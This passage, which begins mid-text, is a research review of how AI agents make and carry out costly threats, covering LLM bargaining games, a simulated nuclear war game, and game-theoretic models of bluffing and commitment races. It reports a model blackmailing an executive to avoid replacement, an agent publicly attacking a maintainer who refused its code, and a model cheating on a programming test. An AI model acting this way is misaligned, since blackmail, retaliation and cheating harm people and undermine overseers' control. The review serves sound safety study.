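Srivastava and Aqlan replayed thousands of the agent's games with different rules, and a version that relied on equilibrium theory alone did much worse against the same opponents. The more successful approach combined calm decisions about the agent's own moves with realistic expectations of other players' moves. Their best-placed agent finished 26th of 71 ranked accounts.

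Fixed rules also make the agent's restraint easy to check. Srivastava and Aqlan reran its recorded decisions through the program, excluding one type of move that involved chance, and reproduced 139,071 of 139,072. The log contained no case of the agent walking away from bargaining. A hundred trials of a language model can't provide the same assurance, especially if its answers vary between trials.

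### Textbook games and imaginary money

Language models are trained on text about the ultimatum game, including both the theoretical prediction and the finding that people reject low offers, so a model may be repeating the literature when it answers. Tak and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the effects of sadness and disgust, which psychologists have described in print for years. A model that rejects $1 out of $10 because the experiment appeared in its training data might behave differently in a dispute over a late delivery.

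Teo found evidence of such recall in the public goods game. The largest Qwen 2.5 model contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds, which matches a standard result in game theory. But when Teo told the model it was in the final round, it still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the settings tested. A player reasoning backward would have contributed nothing, and people usually cut back in the final round. Teo concludes that the model had learned how to respond to a type of game without working out the specific situation.

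That limitation may not apply to stronger models. Teo cites a benchmark by Affonso in which more capable models did stop cooperating in the last round. If the same models also take into account that final-round punishment can't improve anyone's later behaviour, they should be less likely to carry out a threat there. Last-round cooperation is only indirect evidence of this, because a model can stop contributing out of self-interest and still punish others who do the same.

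The money is also imaginary. In one of Tak and colleagues' transcripts, the larger Qwen3 model was asked to choose between receiving $20 and $30. It reasoned that an AI can't receive money and concluded that it was indifferent between the two. A model that treats nothing as being at stake can punish unfairness at no real cost, just as a person can claim they would turn down an insulting offer without having to do it.

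This objection is weaker for AI than for people, because a deployed agent usually has no money of its own either, and any loss from a failed negotiation falls on its user. A game played for points can provide some evidence about whether an agent would back down to avoid that loss, though a model might take a user's real losses more seriously than a score in an experiment.

Prompt wording can also change the results. Teo described the same sanction as a punishment, a deduction, a fee or the assignment of points, without changing what it cost or how much it took away. In groups of the 14-billion-parameter model, average contributions in the last round ranged from 5.9 tokens with "points" to 10.7 with "punishment". The harsher word didn't consistently raise or lower contributions across model sizes, so a developer couldn't have predicted the effect from its tone. Li and Shirado used one wording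 for each game, so some of the differences between their model families could reflect how each model responded to that wording.

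## Whether language models follow through on their own threats

When a model rejects a low offer, it carries out a threat that nobody has stated. In most disputes between companies or governments, one side states its threat first and the other responds. A language model that has written a threat might carry it out to stay consistent, or might just as easily drop it. Experimenters have often recorded the threats that models make, but seldom what the models do after the target refuses.

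### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

The most detailed evidence comes from a war game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the other two models and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

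On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It could also make a conditional threat of the form "if you do X, we will do Y". Both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options. Payne numbered the options, but the models saw only their descriptions.

| Number | Options |
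|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their starting positions |
| 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signalling, a test explosion, threats against enemy forces |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes short of all-out war |
| 850 and 950 | A threat to destroy cities, a final warning |
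| 1000 | All-out nuclear war |

The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 territory points won the game outright. Payne counted an action as matching the model's announced signal if it was within 50 points of that signal.

| Model | Action matched the signal | Action was more forceful | Action was less forceful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
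| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

The first column shows how often each model's action matched its signal, which is different from the share of threats it carried out. A model that announced restraint and then showed restraint also scored a match, and GPT-5.2 did this often. Signals in this game were announcements with no demand attached, and the rival couldn't see them until the turn was over, so it had no chance to comply or refuse before the model acted.

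The 50-point margin is also stricter on some parts of the ladder than on others. A model that announced a ground advance (70) but imposed sanctions instead (30) scored a match. One that announced a nuclear threat (350) and carried out a limited strike (450) did not, although the two options are adjacent on the ladder.

This affects one of Payne's main findings about Claude. Claude matched its signals in 84% of its actions below 200 but went further than it had announced in 70% of those between 200 and 500 and 60% of those above 500. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust while little is at stake and exploiting it later. But some of the difference must come from the margin, and some from sorting the results by action rather than by signal. If Claude had announced a nuclear strike and then carried out only a border raid, the turn would have counted among the low actions. So although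 Claude never fell short of its signal in an action above 500, it may not have carried out all its gravest threats.

### How rivals responded to conditional threats

The conditional threats are closer to the threat game. Payne found 285 of them, including 241 by GPT-5.2 and 34 by Claude. The rival de-escalated on the next turn in 77 cases (27%) and kept going or escalated in the other 208.

The 27% describes the targets' behaviour, not how often threats were carried out. The remaining 73% doesn't measure refusals either, because a state told not to use nuclear weapons complies by not using them, even if it continues its conventional attack. Payne doesn't report how often rivals de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so it is unclear whether the threats had any effect. Rivals de-escalated 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions, including signalling. No model chose any of the eight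 concessions during the tournament.

Payne writes that GPT-5.2 consistently failed to back its threats with comparable action, but doesn't count how many it carried out. Counting would be difficult, because many of the threats were vague. In one game, GPT-5.2 warned that further advances or nuclear use would lead to "appropriate measures", which could mean almost any response. Claude was already using nuclear weapons on that turn, while GPT-5.2 only announced that it was considering them.

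The models also rated each other's resolve, which the instructions described partly as following through on conditional threats. Rivals called GPT-5.2's resolve highly credible in 51% of their ratings, compared with 46% for Claude and 26% for Gemini, even though GPT-5.2 made the most empty threats. According to Payne, rivals trusted GPT-5.2 to do what it said because it usually announced restraint. If so, the ratings reflect general reliability more than readiness to carry out threats.

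### Deadlines

Nine of the games could run for 40 turns. The other twelve had an announced deadline between turn 12 and turn 20, when the side holding more territory would win. The deadline affected GPT-5.2 far more than the other two models. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against them, and its highest action was typically 175. With one, it won six of eight, and its highest action was typically 900. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

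On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was behind, with "no future turn to recover". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Payne suggests that training on human approval had made the model restrained, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome that restraint. The deadline may not be the only cause, because several of these scenarios also described graver dangers, such as an imminent attack or the overthrow of the government.

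In the threat game, a known last round removes the reputational reason to carry out a threat, but in Payne's game the last turn gave the models a new reason to attack, because any territory they gained would decide the winner. Nuclear war destroyed both sides' forces, but neither side needed them after the last turn. A subgame-perfect agent that cared only about winning might therefore have launched the same strike even if it had not threatened to.

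### A warning dismissed as a bluff

In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 faced Gemini in a scenario where defeat meant the end of the government. On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat but launched a conventional offensive instead. On turn 19, Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and decided to "call that bluff". British citizens in the surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz thought a machine-controlled threat was more likely to be carried out, but Gemini judged GPT-5.2 by its record of backing down.

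On the same turn, GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of several nuclear strikes (725) and chose exactly that. It described the strikes as limited to military targets in the disputed area. But the simulation included random accidents, so a nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of rising by one to three steps, depending on how risky the model judged the situation. This one rose by three, to all-out nuclear war, and destroyed Gemini's state. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text makes clear that the accident rule caused it.

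GPT-5.2 did what it had announced, but Gemini couldn't have read that announcement before moving. The warnings Gemini dismissed came from earlier turns. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that it was losing territory and that turn 19 would "set conditions for Turn 20". It didn't treat the strikes as punishment for ignoring the warnings, and it would have had the same reason to attack if it had never threatened anyone.

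In another deadline game, GPT-5.2 chose the final warning (950), and a random accident raised that to all-out war as well, so the model made the threat but didn't choose to carry it out. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. It did so in a scenario where both sides were told they would face annihilation if they hesitated, and it was trying to strike first rather than punish a refusal.

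Claude threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64% of its games and never launched an all-out attack. Its reasoning was that such a threat could show resolve without using strategic weapons. In these games, a threat could gain territory even if the target ignored it, whereas in the threat game it gains nothing unless the target gives in. Once either side had used a nuclear weapon, threatening cities (850) gained more territory than a campaign of nuclear strikes (725). So although Claude's behavior looks like the subgame-perfect pattern of making a threat and then not carrying it out, its incentives were different from those in the threat game.

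### Did following through cost the models anything?

An act counts as carrying out a threat at a loss only if the threatener loses by punishing, gains nothing from it later, and is free to stop. The models in Payne's game were mostly free to stop, since they could choose any of the 30 options on every turn, but some scenarios included a warning that backing down would drive allies away.

The game doesn't meet the other two conditions. Suppose a rival is fighting an all-out conventional war (100 points) and a model has to choose between a conventional offensive (80) and a limited nuclear strike (450). The offensive leaves the model 20 points below its rival, so it loses territory, while the strike puts it 350 points above, so it gains territory. The strike also damages the model's own forces, but the game rewards victory, not the number of surviving soldiers. Except on the last turn, carrying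 out a threat could also influence how the rival behaved later, and the models often discussed their credibility before making a move.

Li and Shirado found that models were less likely to punish a partner who had not cooperated when they reasoned first, in games where the punisher lost points. In Payne's war game, models also reasoned at length before each move, but they escalated. The two results are compatible because working out the payoffs in the war game favoured escalation.

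Tests of agents in workplace roles leave a similar gap. In the coercion part of *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one agent tried to get another's approval. Conditional threats appeared in 54% of the transcripts and punishment meant as a demonstration in 65%. The share with conditional threats ranged from none to nearly all, depending on the model. In 65% of the transcripts with a threat, the agent also used a tool that increased the risk of harm to a named person.

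These agents clearly did more than threaten, but the percentages are the share of transcripts that contained each tactic. An agent might punish before making a demand, to show what it could do, so the figures don't show how often agents carried out a threat after the target refused. The threats seem to have had little influence. The targets gave approval 943 times after a threat. In those messages, 71 sentences mentioned the threats or their costs, and none gave them as a reason for approving.

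A cleaner experiment would count how many threats a model carries out after its partner refuses the demand, when doing so can only lose it points. The Virginia Tech game would need few changes. The model could send a message to a partner it will never meet again. If the partner takes the larger share anyway, the model could keep its remaining $3 or give it up to take $17 away from the partner. The instructions would say that the session ends there and that nobody else will learn what happened.

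With a model, experimenters could also separate the effect of making a threat from a general readiness to punish, which was difficult with people. They could return to the moment after the refusal, delete the threat from the record and let the same model choose again. If it punished more often with the threat in the record than without it, the difference would measure the effect of having made the threat.

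### Comparisons with experts and later models

Language models are easier to compare with people on how readily they escalate than on how readily they carry out threats. In *Human vs. machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had national security experts and language models play out the same crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario easily swayed them. The game had no nuclear options, and its models are several generations old. An aggressive player may also attack without threatening first, or back down when a threat fails, so the comparison doesn't show whether models carry out threats more often than people do.

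Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne used. In 76 crisis scenarios, each model advised a real nuclear-armed state whether to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. Depending on the model, between 8% and 22% of answers recommended a nuclear threat. Fewer than 2% recommended nuclear use, and none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers did.

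The models made a single decision in each scenario, with no later round in which their threat had failed, so the results don't show whether they would have recommended carrying it out. After a refusal, a model that had recommended a nuclear threat might have recommended a strike, or nothing at all. Jensen and colleagues also collected no human answers for comparison.

GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, used nuclear weapons in 64% of its war games but recommended them in fewer than 2% of its benchmark answers. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts games instead of decisions, and each game gave the model an average of 16 turns in which to use nuclear weapons. The war game also rewarded escalation with territory, while the benchmark didn't score answers.

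In the benchmark, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use only 4.2 percentage points more often when Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Dramatic wording alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why the model behaved so differently in Payne's deadline games, where it was also losing and running out of turns.

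Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the options each time. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If models are as inconsistent about carrying out threats, a single trial is little help in predicting whether a model will follow through. Targets might still give in, since a threat can work even if it isn't certain to be carried out.

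### Models that hold damaging information

A blackmailer who carries out a threat to reveal a secret has nothing left to bargain with.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. This figure counts threats and doesn't measure how often the model revealed the secret after the executive refused.

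The researchers then changed the model's internal state, much as Tak and colleagues had done with sadness and disgust. The model blackmailed more often when they pushed it towards desperation and less often when they pushed it towards calm. A moderate push towards anger also increased blackmail, but a strong one led the model to tell the entire company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

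Telling everyone left the model worse off by the standard of the threat game, because it gave up its chance of stopping the replacement. But the model wasn't carrying out a threat the executive had refused, since it never gave the executive an opportunity to comply. In Hirshleifer's account, anger supports a threat only if the angry party spares those who comply. Strong artificial anger removed that condition, and the model did the harm regardless of what the executive might have done. The researchers imposed this state, so the result doesn't show that Claude would reach it in an ordinary dispute.

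In a separate programming test in the same work, pushing the model towards desperation made it cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. If anger can work the same way during a negotiation, the target might not notice it from the model's messages, but a developer who monitors the model's internal activity might detect it.

To measure whether an assistant will carry out a threat when doing so leaves it worse off, the blackmail test would have to continue past the executive's refusal and give the assistant something to lose. An assistant that is about to be shut down has nothing to lose by revealing the secret. The executive could, for example, refuse to cancel the replacement but offer to keep the assistant in a smaller role, which it would lose if it revealed the affair.

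Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has made the blackmail threat in this test, whereas Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. The technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), adds that developers had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Those two models' scores are therefore weaker evidence of a general change than the scores of later models, which had no such training.

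Kutasov and colleagues also concluded that Claude blackmailed because its safety training at the time, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, hadn't prepared it to act as an agent with tools. In an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A language model may therefore pick up habits from fictional machines as well as from people.

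The newer models never blackmail anyone in the test, so it can't show whether they would carry out a threat after the target refused. They could still face that decision if a user made the threat and then left the model to deal with the refusal.

At least one agent has retaliated against a real person after a refusal. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The harm followed a refusal, as in the threat game, but Lynch and colleagues mention no earlier threat. An agent gives up very little by publishing an article, and this one could still have reversed the decision, so the agent had something to gain.

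## How costly execution changes the risk of conflict

Nobody has yet measured how often AI agents carry out threats at a loss after the target refuses, so any estimate of how this habit would affect conflict has to start from assumptions. In the threat game, harm does not always rise with the number of agents that have the habit when bluffers and targets can adjust to how common it is.

### Bluffers and rigid threateners

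Suppose many threateners and targets meet in pairs, each only once. As before, the demand is worth 10, and carrying out the threat costs the target 30 and the threatener 2. Making a threat now also costs the threatener *t*, which is 1 in the examples below. A share *m* of threateners are rigid, meaning they always threaten and always carry out the threat if the target refuses. The rest are bluffers, who threaten if they expect to gain from it but never carry out the threat. Targets know *m* but can't tell which kind of threatener they face.

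A target gives in when it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the threat will be carried out. If there are no rigid threateners, every threat is a bluff, so targets refuse and nobody threatens. If rigid threateners make up more than a third of the population, more than a third of threats are genuine even when all the bluffers threaten too. Everyone then threatens, every target gives in, and nobody has to carry out a threat.

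Neither outcome can last when *m* is between zero and a third. If all the bluffers threatened, too few threats would be genuine and targets would refuse them all. If no bluffers threatened, targets would always give in, and bluffing would pay. The population is in equilibrium when bluffers threaten with the probability *b* that keeps the target's belief at exactly a third:

*m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)*b*) = 10/30, which gives *b* = 2*m* / (1 − *m*).

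Targets refuse just often enough that bluffers break even. A bluff costs *t* and gains 10 if it works, so targets give in with probability *t*/10. When *m* = 0.1 and *t* = 1, bluffers threaten 22% of the time, targets refuse 90% of threats, and threats are carried out in 9% of encounters.

| Rigid threateners | Bluffers who threaten | Encounters with a threat | Encounters in which the target pays | Encounters that end in execution |
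|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 11% | 15% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 22% | 30% | 3% | 9% |
| 20% | 50% | 60% | 6% | 18% |
| 30% | 86% | 90% | 9% | 27% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The harm from threats that are carried out is greatest when the share of rigid threateners is just below the threshold, where almost 30% of encounters end with a threat carried out. Just above the threshold, this harm falls to zero. If a safety measure lowered the share of rigid threateners from 40% to 30%, the proportion of encounters in which a threat is carried out would rise from zero to 27%. Lowering the share from 30% to 10% would cut that proportion by two thirds.

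Targets are no better off above the threshold. A target's average loss per encounter is 30*m* below the threshold, rising steadily to 10, and stays at 10 above it. Someone who counted only executed threats would mistake a population in which everyone gives in to extortion for a peaceful one.

Data on refused threats would also be misleading. When *m* is anywhere between zero and the threshold, threateners carry out exactly a third of refused threats, because bluffs increase in proportion to genuine threats. The execution rate would be the same whether 5% or 30% of the population were rigid threateners. To find *m*, researchers would have to test the agents themselves.

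The harm also depends on agents being rigid both when they threaten and when they punish. With *m* at 0.1, a rigid threatener loses an average of 1.8 per encounter. If it thought ahead, it would threaten only if at least a quarter of targets gave in. But if that many gave in, every bluffer would threaten, fewer than a third of threats would be genuine, and targets would stop giving in. So if all threateners thought ahead, there would be no threats and no harm as long as fewer than a third of them would carry out their threats.

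People who reject low ultimatum offers are rigid only at the second stage. The demanders in the extortion experiments were closer to rigid at both stages, although the rules invited them to make demands. A spiteful agent might also threaten when it expects the target to refuse, because it wants the harm for its own sake.

### When targets misjudge the risk or refuse on principle

Suppose 40% of threateners are rigid but targets believe that only 10% are, and bluffers know what the targets believe. Targets then refuse 90% of threats, and 36% of encounters end in execution, compared with none if targets knew the true share. If targets instead believe that 40% are rigid when only 10% are, they give in to every threat and lose 10 each time. They would lose only 3 on average by refusing every threat.

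Underestimating how often AI systems carry out costly threats therefore leads to executed threats, while overestimating it leads to extortion. If AI systems can't signal that their threats are sincere, as Clifton suggests, targets may be more likely to underestimate them. Targets would get some warning, though, because threateners would carry out more of the refused threats than targets expected (three quarters instead of a third in the first example).

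Other targets refuse to give in whether or not they believe the threat will be carried out. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes threats feasible, cites the United States' public policy of never paying ransom to terrorists as an example. The essay also argues that threats are pointless in a population whose members never give in and are quick to punish extortionists.

In the population described here, refusing on principle protects targets only if nearly all of them do it. Suppose 40% of threateners are rigid and 20% of targets always refuse. The other targets still give in, bluffing is still worthwhile, and threats are carried out in 8% of encounters. If half of the targets always refuse, that share rises to 20%. Bluffing stops being worthwhile only when more than 90% refuse. Even then, rigid threateners continue, and they carry out their threats in nearly 40% of encounters.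 They would stop only if they considered the likely outcome before threatening and more than 75% of targets refused.

Language models may already resemble such targets. In the nuclear crises that Payne simulated, no model made a concession, and rivals usually pressed on after a threat. Payne suggests that models may learn in training to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring rules, which rewarded escalation, could also explain much of this behavior.

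### Threats on both sides

So far, only one party could make a threat. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. The one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. The Effective Altruism Foundation's edition of Clifton's agenda uses Chicken to describe two agents that can each commit to a threat. The payoffs below use the figures from the threat game, with the row player's payoff first.

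| | Other side holds back | Other side commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **Commits** | 10, −10 | −32, −32 |

If both commit, each loses 30 when the other carries out its threat and 2 from carrying out its own. If they choose at the same time and nothing favours either side, in equilibrium each commits with probability 10/32, or about 31%, so both commit in about 10% of disputes.

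Suppose a share *m* of parties are rigid, meaning they always commit. As long as *m* is below 31%, the calculating parties commit less often to compensate, and the collision rate stays at 10%. Above that, the calculating parties never commit, so collisions happen only when two rigid parties meet. The collision rate is then *m*², which is 16% when *m* is 40% and 36% when *m* is 60%. In the one-sided game, a high *m* ended executions because targets could give in, but in Chicken it makes them more common.

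Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how 15 language models choose in situations like this in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They used GPT-5.1 to turn published descriptions of AI risks into short scenarios, 379 of which had the structure of Chicken. On average, the models reached an outcome with the highest combined payoff 77% of the time, with rates from 36% for Qwen3 8B to 92% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

A crash never counts as such an outcome, but one side giving way often does, so the score isn't an exact measure of how often a model stood firm. The models made a single choice in a written scenario and never had to decide later whether to do the harm. The results are therefore evidence about whether models enter a dangerous confrontation, not about whether they carry out a threat once it has failed.

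Real disputes can also drag on, as in the model in *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000), where two players bargain over how to divide a sum. Either may be an obstinate type, who always demands a fixed share and rejects anything less. An ordinary player can pretend to be obstinate, much as a bluffer imitates a rigid threatener. If their demands add up to more than the whole sum, each waits for the other to concede, and both lose by waiting. Ordinary players concede at random times, so the longer a player holds out, the more likely that player is to be obstinate.

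The player who is more likely to be obstinate has the advantage. Suppose two equally impatient players each demand 60% of a sum, and the first is obstinate with probability 10% and the second with probability 1%. The chance that the second player holds out at the start is the ratio of the second probability to the first, one tenth, so it concedes immediately 90% of the time. An ordinary first player can expect 58% of the sum and an ordinary second player 40%. If both are obstinate with probability 10%, neither concedes at the start, and an ordinary player on either side can expect only 40%, because the loss from waiting cancels out the gain from the other's concessions.

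Developers therefore have a reason to make a bargaining agent look more stubborn than its rivals, but they gain nothing if every developer does the same. Abreu and Gul also find that delay disappears as the chance of obstinacy approaches zero. In their theory, a player becomes stronger by asking for less, which discourages greedy demands. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* extends this kind of theory to threats to walk out. If one player can set a deadline in this way, the deal becomes efficient and favours that player.

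### Why rational parties fight

Political scientists have long asked why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) points out that there should normally be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second, so both would do better with any division that gives the first between 50 and 70.

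Fearon set aside irrational leaders and leaders who leave others to bear the harm of their wars, and asked why rational states might still fail to reach such a settlement. One reason is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. A state knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and it can get a better deal by exaggerating them. Another is a commitment problem, which arises when a settlement exists but one side would later have a reason to break it. Fearon also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, but found this explanation less convincing. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are also commitment problems.

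Rigid threateners are irrational in the sense that Fearon set aside, but they also create a private information problem for everyone else. Each threatener knows whether it would carry out its threat, and a bluffer has every reason to claim that it would. Targets that refuse most threats are responding sensibly to that uncertainty, and some of them are harmed as a result. Among the parties that lose in the first example, only a tenth of the threateners are irrational.

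Laboratory evidence supports the commitment explanation more strongly. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, designed experiments to separate the two causes and found that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. Private information made no significant difference when power was shifting between the players. Quek didn't test private information when power was stable, as it is in the threat game, so the experiments don't show how much uncertainty about bluffers matters in that game.

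Even if AI systems could make binding promises, that might not solve both problems. Hammond and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the ability to make credible commitments may also allow credible threats. An extortionist sometimes needs both a credible threat and a credible promise. For example, a criminal who encrypts a company's files can demand more if the company trusts the criminal to restore them after payment.

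### Racing to commit first

In the Chicken example, the party that commits first gains 10 if the other sees the commitment before making its own. The slower party loses 10, so both have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this pressure would be strong among agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat unless its reputation matters enough, and makes threats when it thinks its victim will give in. Whoever commits first can therefore control how the other behaves.

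The danger is that agents may commit before they have thought carefully or learned what others have done. In Kokotajlo's example, two highly capable AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying by different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have got. When the systems meet years later, this difference leads them to war.

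These standards can easily conflict. Suppose systems A and B are dividing 100 hours of computing time, and B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 hours and B about 33, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to about 117 hours. Each then treats the other's demand as bullying and is ready to carry out a threat in what it regards as self-defence.

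Even agents that check each other's commitments could commit too soon. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may do this before either sees what the other has done.

Suppose two sides each commit at a random moment within a set period, and each takes one day to verify the other's commitment. They collide if the second commits less than a day after the first. The chance of this is about 2% if the period is 100 days and 75% if it is two days. The risk of conflict therefore rises if AI speeds up commitment more than verification, but doesn't change if it speeds up both by the same factor.

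AIs could reduce the risk of conflict by making their commitments conditional, so that each drops its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI might decide to commit unconditionally because it fears that others will exploit a conditional commitment by making high demands.

Commitment races remain a conjecture, and Kokotajlo says he holds his claims about them weakly. One objection is that threats and costly fights are rare in human society today. One of Kokotajlo's replies is that an AI could bind itself by altering its own code, whereas a person can't simply choose to stay resolved for life. But in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, people used binding commitments less than theory predicts. None of the experiments on AI agents described so far let the agents bind themselves before bargaining. AI agents might be as cautious as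 those people, or they might better recognize the advantage of binding themselves.

### What the readiness to punish prevents

In the examples so far, threateners have demanded something they had no right to. But a habit of carrying out threats at a loss can protect people from aggression. Suppose one party can take 10 from another, and the victim can then give up 2 to inflict a loss of 30 on the aggressor. The victim doesn't need to announce a threat, because the aggressor already knows that retaliation is possible. Taking the 10 is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below a third.

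If 40% of potential victims would retaliate at a loss, aggressors take nothing, so nobody has to retaliate. If only 10% would, aggressors take 10 from everyone, and a tenth of encounters end in retaliation. The threshold is the same as for extortion, but here widespread willingness to retaliate protects people. Lowering the share who would retaliate from 40% to 30% would expose every potential victim to theft, and 30% of encounters would end in retaliation.

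*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that retaliation, for example through the courts, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare. In the essay's example, Alice can spend $500 to destroy $10,000 of Bob's money. If Bob is certain to respond by spending $1,000 to destroy $2,000 of hers, carrying out the threat costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. This gives Alice less reason to make the threat, but if she carries it out anyway, both lose more than they would without retaliation.

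In the population of bluffers, such a deterrent can be too weak to reduce the total amount of punishment. Suppose a tenth of targets, whether or not they pay, will accept a loss of 2 to inflict a loss of 30 on anyone who threatens them. This lowers the threatener's average payoff from each threat by 3. With 10% rigid threateners, targets then refuse 60% of threats instead of 90%, and threateners carry out threats in 6% of encounters instead of 9%. But targets now punish threateners in 3% of encounters, so the combined rate of punishment by both sides is still 9%.

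If slightly more than 30% of targets punish threats, no bluffer can gain by threatening, even if every target pays. Only rigid threateners still make threats, and targets pay them because the threats are genuine. Punishment of any kind then falls to about 3% of encounters. A strong deterrent therefore prevents most of the destruction that a weak one would only shift from one side to the other, provided that threateners don't retaliate when punished.

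Experiments offer some evidence that willingness to punish improves behaviour. At Virginia Tech, people shared more often when their partners could send threats. In Diplomacy, the optimised offender kept almost all its agreements when it faced agents that retaliated. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports a similar pattern in repeated games among 25 models. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth, when nobody could respond.

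In the prisoner's dilemma that Affonso used, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate, and a player that defects against a cooperator gets 5, so betraying a cooperating partner in the last round gains 2 points. A partner known to punish betrayal after the game, even at a loss to itself, could remove the temptation by taking away more than 2 points. A subgame-perfect partner couldn't, because it wouldn't punish at a loss once the game was over. Affonso didn't give the models the option to punish after the game, so it is an inference that this would have changed Gemini's behaviour.

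Other models kept cooperating without the prospect of punishment. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. If agents like this became common, willingness to punish at a loss would be less useful, though it might still protect a partner that couldn't identify them.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports that every game ended in conflict when the language models playing it knew how many rounds there would be. In each round the models could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game, so nobody could retaliate. The result therefore supports the idea that the prospect of future rounds discourages attacks, but not specifically that the prospect of punishment does. Adding a third agent raised the chance of war by 16.3 percentage points.

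Evidence from nuclear strategy suggests that willingness to carry out a ruinous threat may help more with defence than with extortion. Sechser and Fuhrmann, as Schwartz and Horowitz recount, found little evidence that nuclear weapons help states do more than protect themselves. Their explanation is that threats to use the weapons for gain aren't believable. Other scholars, including Kroenig, disagree. Even a defensive threat can be hard to believe when it protects someone else. The French president Charles de Gaulle, for example, doubted that the Americans would sacrifice one of their cities to defend Paris.

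An AI that always backed down would therefore be harmless as an extortionist, but others could easily exploit it. It is hard to keep an AI ready to retaliate against aggression without also leaving it ready to enforce any demand. The extortion experiments suggest that people don't reliably separate the two.

### How AI could shift beliefs and behaviour

Speed could change both how often agents carry out threats and what targets expect. An AI that acts faster than its overseer can respond is in effect unsupervised, which raises *m* if the AI is more punitive than the overseer and lowers it if the AI is less punitive. Schwartz and Horowitz report that scholars disagree about military AI. Some expect conflicts to escalate before people can step in, while others expect earlier and more accurate warnings to give leaders more time.

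Faster interactions would also give targets more cases to learn from, so targets would correct mistaken beliefs sooner, but only if they could find out what happened to others who refused. No experiment described so far has measured how speed affects both sides of a threat.

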